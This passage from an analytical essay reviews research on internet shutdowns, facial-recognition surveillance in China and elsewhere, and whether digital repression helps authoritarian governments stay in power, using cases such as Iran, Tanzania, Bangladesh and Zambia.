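She explains this as a trade-off between disrupting opponents and spying on them. A government that leaves people online can learn whom to arrest or kill, while one that disconnects them loses that source of names and has to attack whole neighbourhoods. This is Xu's distinction between jailing chosen organisers and repressing everybody, and here the government itself makes the choice.

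The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. An army that has already decided to shell a town may cut the town's internet first, and shelling destroys phone masts. Limited internet access and indiscriminate killing would then occur together even if the army had no use for intelligence from the network. Syria was also at war, and a police force facing a peaceful march may not react the same way to losing information.

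### Whether shutdowns stop protests

The best-known study concerns Egypt, where President Hosni Mubarak's government cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011. In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), Navid Hassanpour used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time to separate an event's effect from existing trends. He concluded that the cut spread the protests to more places. People who couldn't follow events from home had to go out to learn what was happening, and they gathered locally because they couldn't coordinate around one square.

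Organisers had already called for mass protests on 28 January, a Friday, when crowds leave the mosques together, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing phones from the effect of the timing.

Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) found that shutdowns in India were associated with higher levels of violent protest, while the results for peaceful protest were unclear. He suggests that shutdowns hinder peaceful marches more than riots because marches need more coordination. With Moses Karanja and Nicholas Opiyo, he then compared shutdowns with protest records in African countries in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (2020). They found that shutdowns did not reliably reduce protest, and demonstrations that already had momentum often continued.

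Governments cut the internet when they expect trouble, so heavy protest after a shutdown doesn't show that it failed. Because of this selection problem, OHCHR's observation that many shutdowns were followed by spikes in violence is also weak evidence about their effects.

Nepal is a clearer example of a shutdown backfiring, because the protests began over the shutdown. On 4 September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered under its new rules. Mass protests followed and soon expanded to corruption and the economy. Security forces reportedly killed more than 75 people. The government lifted the ban on 8 September, and the prime minister resigned within days.

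Governments also differ in how easily they can order a shutdown. Tina Freyburg and Lisa Garbe's *Blocking the Bottleneck* (2018), a study of presidential elections in sub-Saharan Africa, found that shutdowns occurred in authoritarian states and were more likely where the state owned most of an internet provider. A private company can question or publicise an order, at some risk to its licence, while a state company has less reason to. Carter and Carter estimate that shutdowns rose in autocracies after Huawei transfers, and both findings suggest that shutdowns depend on a government's means as well as its motives.

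### Tanzania, October 2025

Tanzanians voted for a president and parliament on 29 October 2025. The main opposition leader, Tundu Lissu, was in jail on a treason charge, and President Samia Suluhu Hassan had no serious competitor. The internet went down across the country as people voted, according to the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker.

The government had prepared for this over several years. In 2020 it restricted VPNs, which let people get around blocks by connecting through another country, and limited social media during that year's election. Rosson and Anthonio count one shutdown in 2020 and eight in 2025, several of which were blocks on social media platforms.

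The cut in October lasted five days and coincided with a power failure and a curfew. Access Now's partners reported that the authorities extended the order to satellite internet, which normally lets people bypass local phone companies. Protests broke out over the election, and security forces responded with live fire. Amnesty International found that they had used unlawful lethal force and taken away bodies. The activist Maria Sarungi says they killed thousands of people. The blackout is one reason the number is hard to establish.

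People still filmed the shootings, and activists got the footage out of the country in small batches and released more when the connection returned. Here the shutdown mainly delayed the news, which fits what Gohdes found in Syria.

The electoral commission gave Hassan about 98% of the vote. With the main challenger in jail, the government hardly needed a shutdown to win. It had more reason to fear how people would react to the result. The shutdown on polling day made it harder for them to organise or to show each other what the police were doing.

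### Iran, January to May 2026

Iran already had one of the world's strictest systems of online censorship. It had blocked WhatsApp, Instagram and both main app stores during the 2022 protests. After its war with Israel in June 2025, it made using unauthorised satellite terminals a crime, with a possible death sentence for anyone who used one to act against the regime.

Iran's government cut the whole country off from the internet on 8 January 2026, when mass protests broke out. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka used daily scans to count the computers in Iran that were visible from outside the country. The number fell from about 935,000 to 46,000 by 12 January and 19,000 by 24 January. Networks belonging to separate companies collapsed at the same time, which suggests that the government cut the connection at the state's international gateway. The authorities also jammed satellite connections.

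The connection returned on 25 January. By 12 February a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings in the crackdown and was investigating more than 11,730 other cases. Killing on this scale during a blackout matches the pattern in Gohdes's work, but it doesn't show that the security forces killed more people because they couldn't see online whom to arrest. They might have opened fire on the crowds anyway.

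The second shutdown had a different cause. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and on 1 March nearly all the visible computers stopped responding. By late March about 10,000 still responded, roughly 1% of the normal number. The shutdown lasted 86 days, until 26 May. A government under air attack has military reasons to cut communications, so this shutdown is much weaker evidence of domestic repression than the first, although it also silenced the opposition.

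Sources disagree about whether Iran's January blackout ended. The Internet Society's August 2026 report described it as ongoing. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) says the authorities restructured the internet so that only a privileged few could reach global platforms. That may explain the disagreement, because computers in Iran can be visible from abroad while most Iranians still can't open a foreign website.

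### Strength or failed surveillance

If Gohdes is right, a government that can identify its opponents online should prefer to leave them connected. China seems to fit this pattern. Access Now attributes the country's low number of recorded shutdowns partly to censorship and surveillance, which make cutting the network less necessary, though it adds that activists there take great risks to report a shutdown. A total blackout is also expensive. The World Bank estimated that shutdowns cost Myanmar nearly $2.8 billion between February and December 2021.

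On this view, Iran's January shutdown was an admission that years of monitoring and arrests had not prevented an uprising, though the state still had the force to crush the protests. Uganda's government also cut the internet around its election in January 2026, and President Museveni began a seventh term. But the governments of Nepal in 2025 and Bangladesh in 2024 fell soon after shutdowns. A shutdown is therefore a sign that a government is worried, but a poor guide to whether it will survive.

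The trade-off between shutting down the internet and monitoring people through it may be weakening. Iran has a domestic network that keeps government and other critical services running while the country is cut off from the outside world. Freedom House reports that Russian President Vladimir Putin has tightened control over internet providers so that state-approved websites stay available during shutdowns. People who can use only approved services still produce messages, payments and location data that the security services can examine. How much Iran or Russia learns this way is not publicly known, and people may say little on a network they know the state runs.

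If these systems work, shutdowns will no longer be a sign that surveillance has failed, because a government will be able to cut off its opponents and watch them at the same time. Satellite internet is the main obstacle to that. Governments and armed groups shut down satellite services 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024, mostly by confiscating terminals, arresting their owners or demanding permits. These crude methods require officers to find each dish.

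## Facial recognition and protest in China

China's low number of recorded shutdowns would make sense if its police could use surveillance to stop protests before they grew. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests this using the Chinese finance ministry's database of local government purchases. It examines whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, whether these purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the contracts make the companies that win them more innovative. The same economists built the trade data on surveillance AI.

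### Sorting police purchases from the rest

The study compares prefectures, which usually consist of a city and the surrounding counties. To measure unrest, the economists took 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, the database of news reports they also used in the trade study. About a quarter were protests, such as demonstrations and hunger strikes. The rest were demands, for example for a policy change, and threats, for example of a boycott.

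For purchases, they searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those won by any of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition. Police departments, border and national security units, and offices in charge of political stability or smart city management issued 28,023 of these contracts. Public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools issued another 6,557. In one police contract, a city in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

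Purchases by institutions other than the police provide a check. A hospital that buys facial recognition may be in a rich, well-run city, but its system doesn't help the police find protesters. If unrest falls only after police purchases, wealth and good management are unlikely to be the reason.

Sorting the contracts by seller is imperfect. The list of companies includes Hikvision, which also sells ordinary cameras, so some of these contracts may have little to do with facial recognition.

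### Unrest and the purchases that follow

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts after 18 more events, compared with quarterly averages of 1.7 contracts and 2.4 events. Increases that large occur only in quarters of severe unrest, and the typical response to a single protest is tiny.

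As in their trade study, Beraja and colleagues compared each place with itself over time. They also controlled for population, income, government revenue and earlier purchases. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, peaked in the following quarter and then fell back. Purchases of high-resolution cameras rose about twice as much.

### Using the weather

Unrest and police purchases might still have a common cause. For example, a new local leader might seize farmland, which provokes protests, and also order police equipment he already wanted. To rule this out, the economists used the weather to identify unrest that was unrelated to local policy.

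The economists took 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder, wind and visibility, from the station nearest to each prefecture. On most days the weather makes no difference to unrest because nobody was going to protest anyway, so they combined the measurements with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. A statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest, and the top one was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere. The economists then added up the predictions for each quarter and tested whether police purchases followed the predicted unrest.

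On a day when workers across China are protesting over unpaid wages, a thunderstorm may keep people at home in one city while a similar city stays dry and has a protest. If police in the dry city buy more facial recognition afterwards, the protest is the most likely reason. Weather can also cause protests, since a flood may give people something to protest about. This method can use either effect.

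With this method, the response to unrest was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, almost double the simpler estimate. But the method splits the data at random, and these figures come from one set of splits. When the economists tried 100 sets, the median estimate was 0.24, so the true effect is probably closer to the simpler figure.

The method assumes that weather affects police purchases only through unrest. But a storm can also break cameras or reduce tax revenue. Extreme heat or heavy rain can also raise local crime rates, according to the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals’ sense of safety*. Police might then buy equipment to catch thieves.

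Beraja and colleagues found that weather did not predict purchases when there was no unrest elsewhere. This counts against the explanation that storms led to purchases by breaking cameras or increasing burglaries, since those effects would follow a storm whether or not people were protesting in another province. Controlling for local income and government revenue did not change the result.

### Whether the purchases reduce unrest

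The economists tested whether places where the police already had facial recognition saw less unrest when the weather favoured it. Because of the selection problem, they could not simply compare unrest in prefectures that bought a lot of the technology with unrest in those that bought little.

Weather that favours unrest leads to fewer additional events where police have more facial recognition. When the weather in one quarter is one standard deviation more favourable to unrest than usual, we would expect about 17 more events in a prefecture with an average stock of the technology. With a stock one standard deviation larger, we would expect about 13 more, a quarter fewer. This result narrowly misses the 5% significance level in the simplest version of the analysis, but passes it after controlling for population.

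This finding applies to bad quarters. In average weather, the same larger stock is associated with only about 0.15 fewer events, and the difference is not significant after controlling for population. For cameras and facial recognition together, the effect of bad quarters falls by more than half, but prefectures with large stocks of both had more unrest than others in average weather. We would expect this if police buy most where unrest is most common, so the technology could be reducing unrest more than these figures suggest. The method shows that the technology limits surges of unrest, but not how much it reduces unrest overall.

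Purchases by hospitals, banks and schools had no significant effect. The estimated effect was about a fifth of that for police purchases, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that they differ. The economists found that neither earlier unrest nor local leaders' prospects of promotion changed how a prefecture responded to the weather.

### Other explanations for the quiet

Extra police hiring after a riot does not seem to explain the main result. Hiring fell in the year after a police force bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the recruits got desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. Controlling for past hiring left the result almost unchanged. The software's effect is harder to separate from that of cameras, because police bought both at the same time. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that the software matters, though it may work only in combination with cameras.

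Censorship is a more serious problem. If the officials who buy surveillance technology also get better at keeping protests out of the news, the data will show less unrest even if protest hasn't fallen. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that some scholars think the central government finds such news useful for monitoring local officials. Their counts of unrest were similar to Radio Free Asia's, and their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity. These answers are reasonable, but they depend on censors treating prefectures with a lot of facial recognition much like the others, which nobody can observe directly.

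Even if unrest did fall, the reason is uncertain. In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja said the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest", which implies that people are afraid to protest. The figures would look the same if police had quietly detained the organisers.

Surveillance might also reduce protest by making people more content rather than afraid. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, find that crime fell faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks. To separate the effect of cameras from the reasons cities install them, they use the presence of local camera manufacturers, which made cameras easier to get. An earlier version of the paper, by Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024), also links the cameras to a greater sense of security and higher satisfaction with the government. But if contentment were the main explanation, cameras alone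 should have reduced unrest, and they did not. Some survey respondents in closely watched cities may also have said they were satisfied out of caution.

Protest might also have moved online. Ong's *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* describes how Chinese authorities pay private companies to detect sensitive posts, suppress some of them and keep online anger from turning into street protests. Facial recognition could appear to reduce protest in a city where these companies were preventing much of it. The economists did not measure online dissent, so they can't rule this out.

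### Cameras, software and neighbourhood workers

Newer research supports the distinction between cameras and software. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, covers 136,330 protests, many more than the earlier study, and uses image recognition to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view pictures. The most heavily monitored places had fewer protests within 200 metres of the cameras, and possibly slightly more between 200 and 400 metres away. Across whole cities, having more cameras was not reliably linked to fewer protests, but having bought facial recognition was, especially in cities that also had many cameras.

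One possible explanation is that a visible camera may persuade people to protest round the corner, while software that can identify them lets the police find the organisers beforehand. Some suppliers have designed products for this sort of policing. Dahua, a Chinese camera maker, offered software that alerts the authorities when somebody unfurls a banner, according to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*, though it is not known which police forces use it. The conference paper's result for whole cities is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ from others in other ways.

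Someone also has to act on the information that surveillance collects. Chinese local governments employ large numbers of neighbourhood workers, often called grid workers, who visit households, keep records and settle disputes. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, found that having more of these workers made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, while having more cameras did not. In many neighbourhoods the workers start each month with ten points and lose two to five if they fail to settle complaints and prevent collective action, which can reduce their pay. Unlike a camera, a worker can calm one resident by promising attention and warn another about the consequences of protesting.

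Technology can also help keep workers from shirking. The sociologist Han Zhang studied 51,611 government contracts, some of them for systems that track grid workers' phones and require them to upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Protests fell significantly in cities that monitored their workers this way, according to Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Officials who start tracking workers may be cracking down in other ways at the same time, so the tracking may not account for the whole decline. Still, Zhang's work complicates Xu's suggestion that digital systems let a ruler rely on fewer people, because in these cities the technology made a large workforce more obedient.

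A government that buys Chinese cameras but lacks such a workforce may therefore get less from them. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) predicts that foreign buyers will become noticeably better at surveillance but will not match China, because they lack the Communist Party's organisation.

The effects may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules at first, but that they get used to it and learn how much they can get away with. If the same is true of protest, studies covering only a few years will overstate how much the technology helps the government in the long run.

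### Arrests and spending under the Golden Shield

Xu measured what the authorities did instead of how often people protested. The Golden Shield, the police system in Xu's study, connects population records to ticket offices, hotels and internet cafés. An official in Sichuan told Xu in 2015 that when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to the provincial capital or to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

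Xu identified the prefectures that finished the first phase by 2005 from a list of about 40 that won awards for it from the Ministry of Public Security in 2006. The other 280 or so finished later. Xu treats 3.6% and 11.6% as lower and upper bounds on the increase in spending on police, prosecutors and courts in the winning prefectures. A third method, which gives more weight to counties with similar earlier trends, gives an estimate of 6.9%. The increase does not represent the cost of the system itself, most of which the central government paid.

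Security spending is an imprecise measure of repression because it also pays for catching ordinary criminals. Greitens (2017), in *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity*, warns that people have drawn flawed conclusions about China's coercive power from its rising security budget.

The second phase, which added street cameras, is a better test. The cameras were working in four cities by 2008, in another 22 by 2010 and in a further 470 counties by 2012. The government spread the pilot counties fairly evenly across the provinces to demonstrate the system, and earlier political arrests did not predict which counties it chose. Xu combined the rollout data with records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, of which 82% were for acts such as speech, association and spreading information.

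The increase of 0.1 political prisoners a year in each pilot county is about one more per county per decade, or roughly 60 more a year across all 660 counties. The records include only cases that human rights groups learned about, so the real numbers are probably higher. Without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, the increase is 0.11 or 0.04 per county a year, depending on the method.

Xu also estimated that counties that finished the first phase early spent about 29 million yuan more on security than we would otherwise expect, but 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. The combined shortfall in benefits was larger than the extra security spending, so these counties were not simply moving money to the police.

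The evidence on public services is weaker. Counties with the new cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and grew 4.7% less grain than we would otherwise expect, but the numbers of welfare homes and school pupils did not change. These figures leave out city districts, which make up more than a third of the areas in the study and probably have many of the cameras. Grain harvests may also have fallen because cities were expanding onto farmland, although Xu controls for industrial output and population.

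### What police contracts do for the suppliers

The third part of *AI-tocracy* follows companies after their first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Beraja and colleagues call these contracts politically motivated, although they infer the motive from the timing. Over the next two years, the companies released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five were for commercial customers and three or four were for governments. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contract. When the economists used weather to predict unrest, the estimated increase was about nine products.

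The likely reason is that police contracts provide companies with data as well as money. A police force can give a company access to millions of faces, and an algorithm improved by training on them can also recognise a shop's customers. Consistent with this explanation, companies with police contracts also released more software for storing and managing data than companies with other government contracts.

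Because companies that win contracts in tense times might simply have good political connections, the economists compared police contracts with hospital, bank and school contracts issued in equally tense places. Police contracts led to four to ten more products, depending on the method. In one version, which controls for company size and contract value, the difference could be due to chance. The economists think this version controls for too much, because a bigger contract is one way police work helps a company. Companies with police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. Only 1% of the companies with politically motivated contracts exported at all.

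A count of products is a poor measure of their quality, and the economists accept that most of the products were small inventions. The results held when they counted only new products and major upgrades, or only software that recognises faces in video. The software they used to identify each product's intended customer was right only about 72% of the time, so the split between commercial and government products is approximate.

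Companies without contracts did not seem to suffer, and those in the same group as a contract winner released slightly more commercial software. But the study covers only facial recognition companies, so it can't show whether the boom drew engineers and investment away from other kinds of AI.

Police contracts issued after unrest led to at least as much commercial software as those issued in calmer places. The economists conclude that political motives do not distort innovation. The result also implies that repression may not be necessary for innovation, since police who only wanted to catch thieves could have provided the same data and money. Unrest matters mainly because it leads police to buy more.

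### The loop between repression and innovation

*AI-tocracy* describes how dictatorship and AI innovation can support each other. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI limits later unrest, and the contracts help companies make better AI, which the police can buy next time. Many economists have expected dictatorships to be bad at innovation, because inventors fear that the state will take their property and rulers fear the changes that inventions bring. When the paper appeared, Chinese companies held the top four places in an American government ranking of facial recognition accuracy.

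If the loop is strong enough, the quality of a country's AI and the survival of its government depend on each other. The government has a reason to keep funding its suppliers even when other spending is tight. It also has a reason not to seize their property, which makes them more willing to invest. The suppliers could lose their best customer and best source of data if the government fell. Economic growth might then strengthen the regime instead of creating pressure for democracy.

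Beraja and colleagues tested the steps separately but did not show that the improved software went back to the police and reduced unrest further. They also say that AI is not yet the main reason for China's political stability, and that repression is not the main source of the country's innovation.

Police buy more facial recognition technology when there is unrest, so if it reduces unrest, they should have less reason to buy it. Purchases would keep growing only if officials kept spending out of caution or new grievances kept appearing.

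The economists point to the Soviet Union's aerospace industry and imperial Germany's chemical industry as earlier cases in which innovation and an undemocratic government may have strengthened each other. Both governments still collapsed, Germany's as it lost the First World War and the Soviet Union's amid economic decline. Government demand can also drive innovation in a democracy, as American military research did with the internet.

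The loop needs a domestic industry, which China took years to build. *Securing Authoritarian Capitalism in the Digital Age* (Huang and Tsai, 2022) describes how the state opened the surveillance market to private Chinese companies, which first adapted foreign technology and later developed their own. Few other governments could copy this, although Russia also has leading facial recognition companies. A government that imports the technology may still gain more control over its opponents, but its money, and perhaps its data, will help foreign companies, and it will depend on them for newer versions.

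## Whether governments with these tools stay in power longer

A government can use surveillance to reduce protest and still lose power. In China, unrest surged less where police had bought more facial recognition, but the Communist Party held power throughout the study, so the data can't show whether those purchases made its fall less likely. Testing this requires data from many countries, including some whose rulers fell.

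### Digital repression and the fall of dictatorships

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) is the most direct test. It follows the world's dictatorships from 2001 to 2017 and combines six of V-Dem's expert scores into one index. The scores cover censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and replacing popular platforms with state-controlled ones.

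Each year's score was used to predict what happened the following year, because a regime's fall can change its score for that year. Experts lowered Tunisia's score for 2011, for example, because censorship ended when President Ben Ali fled that January. Matching the 2011 score to events in 2011 would have made it look as if a mild regime had fallen.

Dictatorships faced at least one anti-government protest in 58% of the years studied. When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of a protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The number of protests also fell by about 6% to 10%. Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries can't explain the result. Their example is Cambodia, which temporarily blocked Facebook in 2013 and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the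 internet in 2014. It had 36 protests in 2014 and one in 2017, but the government also used brute force, which could account for much of the decline.

They looked at 41 regime collapses, leaving out regimes that foreign armies overthrew. On average, a dictatorship had a 3.7% chance of collapsing in any year. Comparing regimes with one another, they estimated that an extra unit of digital repression lowered this chance by about 1.3 percentage points. That would be a large effect, reducing the chance of collapse over ten years from about 31% to 22%.

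However, the estimate was not statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used two more common statistical methods. They also tested whether a regime became safer after increasing its own digital repression, and the effect was close to zero and not significant. The difference between regimes might therefore come from something else, such as a disciplined ruling party that is good at both censoring the internet and staying in power. Frantz and colleagues controlled only roughly for party rule, national income and the government's technical capacity.

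Regimes that increased digital repression later used more torture and political killing. If some of them lasted longer, the violence may be why. The digital repression index also leaves out street cameras and spyware, and the data end before most governments had facial recognition.

### Why the raw comparison misleads

Frantz and colleagues also report that surviving dictatorships had much higher average digital repression scores than those that fell. In their ranking of 89 regimes, 15 of the 20 with the least digital repression had ended by 2017, compared with three of the 20 with the most.

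Most of this gap probably comes from timing. Digital repression rose everywhere after 2000, and each regime's average covers only the years it existed. Six of the 15 regimes ended in 2000, including those in Mexico, Serbia and Taiwan, and they scored low because governments then had little social media to censor. The main estimates account for this by removing trends common to all countries.

The ranking is also weak evidence that high-scoring regimes are safe. Tunisia's dictatorship fell despite having the third-highest score, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan. Since the data ended, at least three more regimes in the top 20 have fallen: Sudan's in 2019, and Bangladesh's and Syria's in 2024.

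### Newer studies of rulers and their allies

Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, studied 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that rulers who spread more disinformation online were more likely to stay in office. They think disinformation helps rulers justify purges and deter rivals within the elite. Disinformation is not surveillance, though, so this shows only that some digital tools may help rulers stay in power.

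Martínez Pérez's conference paper *When Algorithms Replace Parties* (2026) examines 65 authoritarian regimes from 2000 to 2023, using Feldstein's index to identify those with AI surveillance. After adopting it, rulers depended on a smaller group of allies, and their parties became more united around them. An earlier summary of the paper also reports that opposition parties held a smaller share of seats in parliament.

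These steps could plausibly entrench rulers, but the paper does not measure whether the rulers lasted longer. A smaller ruling group leaves more people outside it with a reason to want change. The dates of adoption are uncertain, since Feldstein's updated index relies mostly on sources from 2017 onwards. A ruler who was already sidelining his allies might have bought the technology as part of that effort.

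### Zambia

Huawei reportedly helped Zambia's government spy on the bloggers who ran Koswe, or "The Rat", a news site that often criticised President Edgar Lungu. Zambian intelligence officers told The Wall Street Journal that Lungu's press secretary had asked for the help. The press secretary told the newspaper he had "no recollection" of it, according to Open Zambia's *Huawei technicians helped the Zambian government spy on political opponents*.

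Lungu lost the 2021 election comfortably to Hakainde Hichilema. Reading a few bloggers' messages could do little to change how millions of people voted by secret ballot. *Zambia's Messy Election* (Gavin, 2026) credits grassroots organising and young voters, who overcame attacks on opposition rallies and unequal access to the media. The economy was also in trouble, and Zambia had defaulted on its foreign debt the previous November.

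Hichilema has since used similar powers. A 2025 cyber security law made it easier for his government to prosecute online criticism, according to CIVICUS's *Zambia* (2026). In February 2026 police arrested an opposition leader over a Facebook post that showed the president in a coffin. Hichilema won re-election in August with about 60% of the vote. On the last day for challenging the result, armed police and soldiers sealed off the courts. His main opponent, Brian Mundubile, now faces a treason charge, as Hichilema did in 2017, according to *Zambia's Authoritarian Turn* (Masara, 2026). CIVICUS thinks Hichilema would probably have won a fair contest, so the surveillance laws may not have decided this election either.

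### Bangladesh

Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh for 15 years when she fled in August 2024. Among governments that have fallen recently, hers had one of the best-equipped surveillance systems. Bangladesh spent nearly $190 million on at least 160 surveillance technologies between 2015 and 2025, according to a Tech Global Institute investigation reported by Dhaka Stream. The Daily Star's *AL govt's secret surveillance state* (2025) describes police buying tools that could intercept encrypted communications and plant spyware. Counterterrorism was part of the justification. The Daily Star's *Beyond the Shadows* reports that a campaign against violent extremism quickly widened into wiretapping "suspected" citizens.

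The government used this system against the protests that began over quotas for public jobs in the summer of 2024. OHCHR found that intelligence agencies shared information from unlawful surveillance to help police carry out mass arrests in late July. The authorities arrested more than 10,000 people. They also cut the internet repeatedly over 22 days, according to OONI (2025), a project that measures online censorship.

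The protests grew anyway. On 4 August almost 100 people died in clashes, and the government cut mobile internet again and ordered troops to shoot anyone who broke the curfew. That night the army chief and his generals decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians, according to officers who knew of the discussion and were cited in Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal's *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (2024). The next day at least a million people marched on the capital, according to a newspaper account cited in EUAA's *4–5 August 2024* (2025). Police killed many of them, but most soldiers let the crowd through, and Hasina left by helicopter.

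Bangladesh is stronger evidence than Zambia because its surveillance was extensive and the government used it against the movement that overthrew Hasina. The case shows that these tools can fail in a crisis, though they may have helped her survive earlier waves of protest.

### Nepal

Nepal's government banned social media platforms, which set off the protests that brought it down in September 2025. The ban seems to have shortened the government's time in power, but the case is evidence about censorship rather than surveillance, because blocking a platform doesn't identify anybody. Nepal had also had more than a dozen governments since it abolished its monarchy in 2008, so any given prime minister had a high chance of soon losing office even before the ban.

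### Systems that outlast their buyers

Surveillance systems usually outlast the governments that bought them. In Bangladesh, a new elected government took office in February 2026. More than five months later, there was little public sign that it was reviewing the country's surveillance and interception powers, according to a statement by rights groups in Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026). In March 2026, DFRLab's *Digital Authoritarianism* reported that Venezuela's surveillance system was fully operational after the country's leadership changed.

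Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that a facial recognition network is hard to remove once it is connected to national identity databases. They think the danger is greatest in partly democratic countries, because their governments can buy abilities that China took decades to build.

A change of government shows that the last incumbent could be removed, but it may not show much about how hard the next one will be to remove. If surveillance helps whoever is in office, each government could be a little harder to remove than the one before, even though none lasts forever.

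### Governments that lasted

In Uganda, Russia and China, unlike in Zambia, Bangladesh and Nepal, rulers who use these tools have remained in power. But all three governments were well established before they had the tools. Yoweri Museveni had been president of Uganda for 33 years when Huawei's cameras appeared in Kampala. Vladimir Putin had led Russia for most of two decades when Moscow's street cameras began recognising faces. The Communist Party had governed China for almost 50 years when it launched the Golden Shield.

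The survival of governments with these tools shows that surveillance is compatible with long rule, but some governments have lasted just as long with little digital repression. Botswana's ruling party, which had one of the lowest scores in the ranking by Frantz and colleagues, held power from independence in 1966 until it lost the 2024 election.

The list of fallen governments has the opposite problem, because we can't see how long Lungu or Hasina would have lasted without surveillance. Surveillance could help rulers stay in power even if some who use it fall, just as seat belts reduce road deaths even though some people wearing them die. To learn whether it does, we would need to compare rulers who have surveillance with similar rulers who faced similar dangers without it.

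### The comparison that would answer the question

Suppose insecure regimes have a 6% chance of falling each year and secure ones have a 2% chance. All the insecure regimes buy surveillance tools, which reduce their risk to 4%, and the secure regimes buy none. A researcher who compared the groups would find that buyers fell twice as often as non-buyers and might conclude that the tools were useless or harmful, even though they had cut the buyers' risk by a third.

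The selection problem can also make the tools look more effective than they are. If rich, well-organised dictatorships buy the most equipment, they will outlast the others whether or not the equipment works.

A better study would match pairs of regimes on factors such as income, age of the regime, control of the army and recent protests, measured before either had the tools. It would record when each system started working rather than when a newspaper announced it. It would also separate a leader's departure from the fall of a party or a whole regime, since a dictator who hands power to his son leaves office without bringing the opposition any closer to it.

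Even if researchers could perfectly match dictatorships that have the tools with those that don't, there would be too few collapses to study. If half of all dictatorships had the tools, and the tools cut the yearly risk of collapse from 3.7% to 2.4%, researchers would need about 5,500 regime-years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 64 dictatorships were in power in a typical year of the period that Frantz and colleagues studied, so collecting that much data would take roughly 85 years. Unless the effect is much larger, researchers will have to rely heavily on earlier signs, such as protests, election results and arrests within the elite.

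### How surveillance fails to protect rulers

Better information would save some rulers from falling but not others. East Germany's government fell despite its extensive surveillance. By 1989 the Stasi had almost 100,000 regular employees and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million, according to *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright.

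Arresting organisers works best while a movement is small. In Bangladesh, 10,000 arrests would have removed only 1% of a crowd of a million, and by then people were angry about the arrests and killings. In November 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread to several Chinese cities. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a system built to identify individuals struggled against anger that so many people shared. The government soon lifted most restrictions and detained some of the protesters afterwards.

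Better information would have helped these rulers early on, either to find organisers or to learn which grievance to address. Late in a crisis it adds little, because the ruler can already see the crowds. If he stays in power, he might still use footage to punish people later, as Moscow's police do.

Iran's cameras did not prevent enormous protests in January 2026. The government survived because its forces killed thousands of people, possibly more than 30,000 according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. In Bangladesh, the generals refused to have their troops fire on protesters, and the government fell. Differences in surveillance do not seem to explain why one government survived and the other did not.

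Hasina might have gained from knowing her generals' views months earlier, when she could have replaced them. On her last night in power, knowing them would not have helped unless she had other troops to send. EUAA's *Bangladesh Surveillance of Protesters* (2025) lists military intelligence among the agencies with access to the country's interception system, and a ruler who relies on the army to monitor its own generals may learn only what they choose to report.

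Surveillance should help a ruler most against splits within the elite, because plotters have to communicate secretly and a ruler who can read their messages needs to stop only a handful of people. The smaller ruling groups that Martínez Pérez found would make sense if better information lets rulers drop some allies.

Information about threats could also help a ruler judge how much force to use. According to Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part II*, Davenport, Rezaee Daryakenari and Wood studied leaders in Africa and Latin America between 1990 and 2006 and found that coups were more likely when repression looked too weak for the challenge, and revolutions when it was far too harsh. But the people who run a surveillance system may be plotting against the ruler themselves. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, had one of the highest digital repression scores in the world, and his own generals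 removed him in 2019 after months of protest.

**Economic collapse.** Surveillance can warn a ruler that people are angry about prices, but it can't lower prices or pay the army. Zambia's government knew about its debts without intercepting anyone's messages. Information is somewhat more useful to a ruler who still has a little money and can spend it in the places closest to revolt. A ruler with no money has to rely on force, and unpaid soldiers may not be willing to use it.

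### How strong the evidence is

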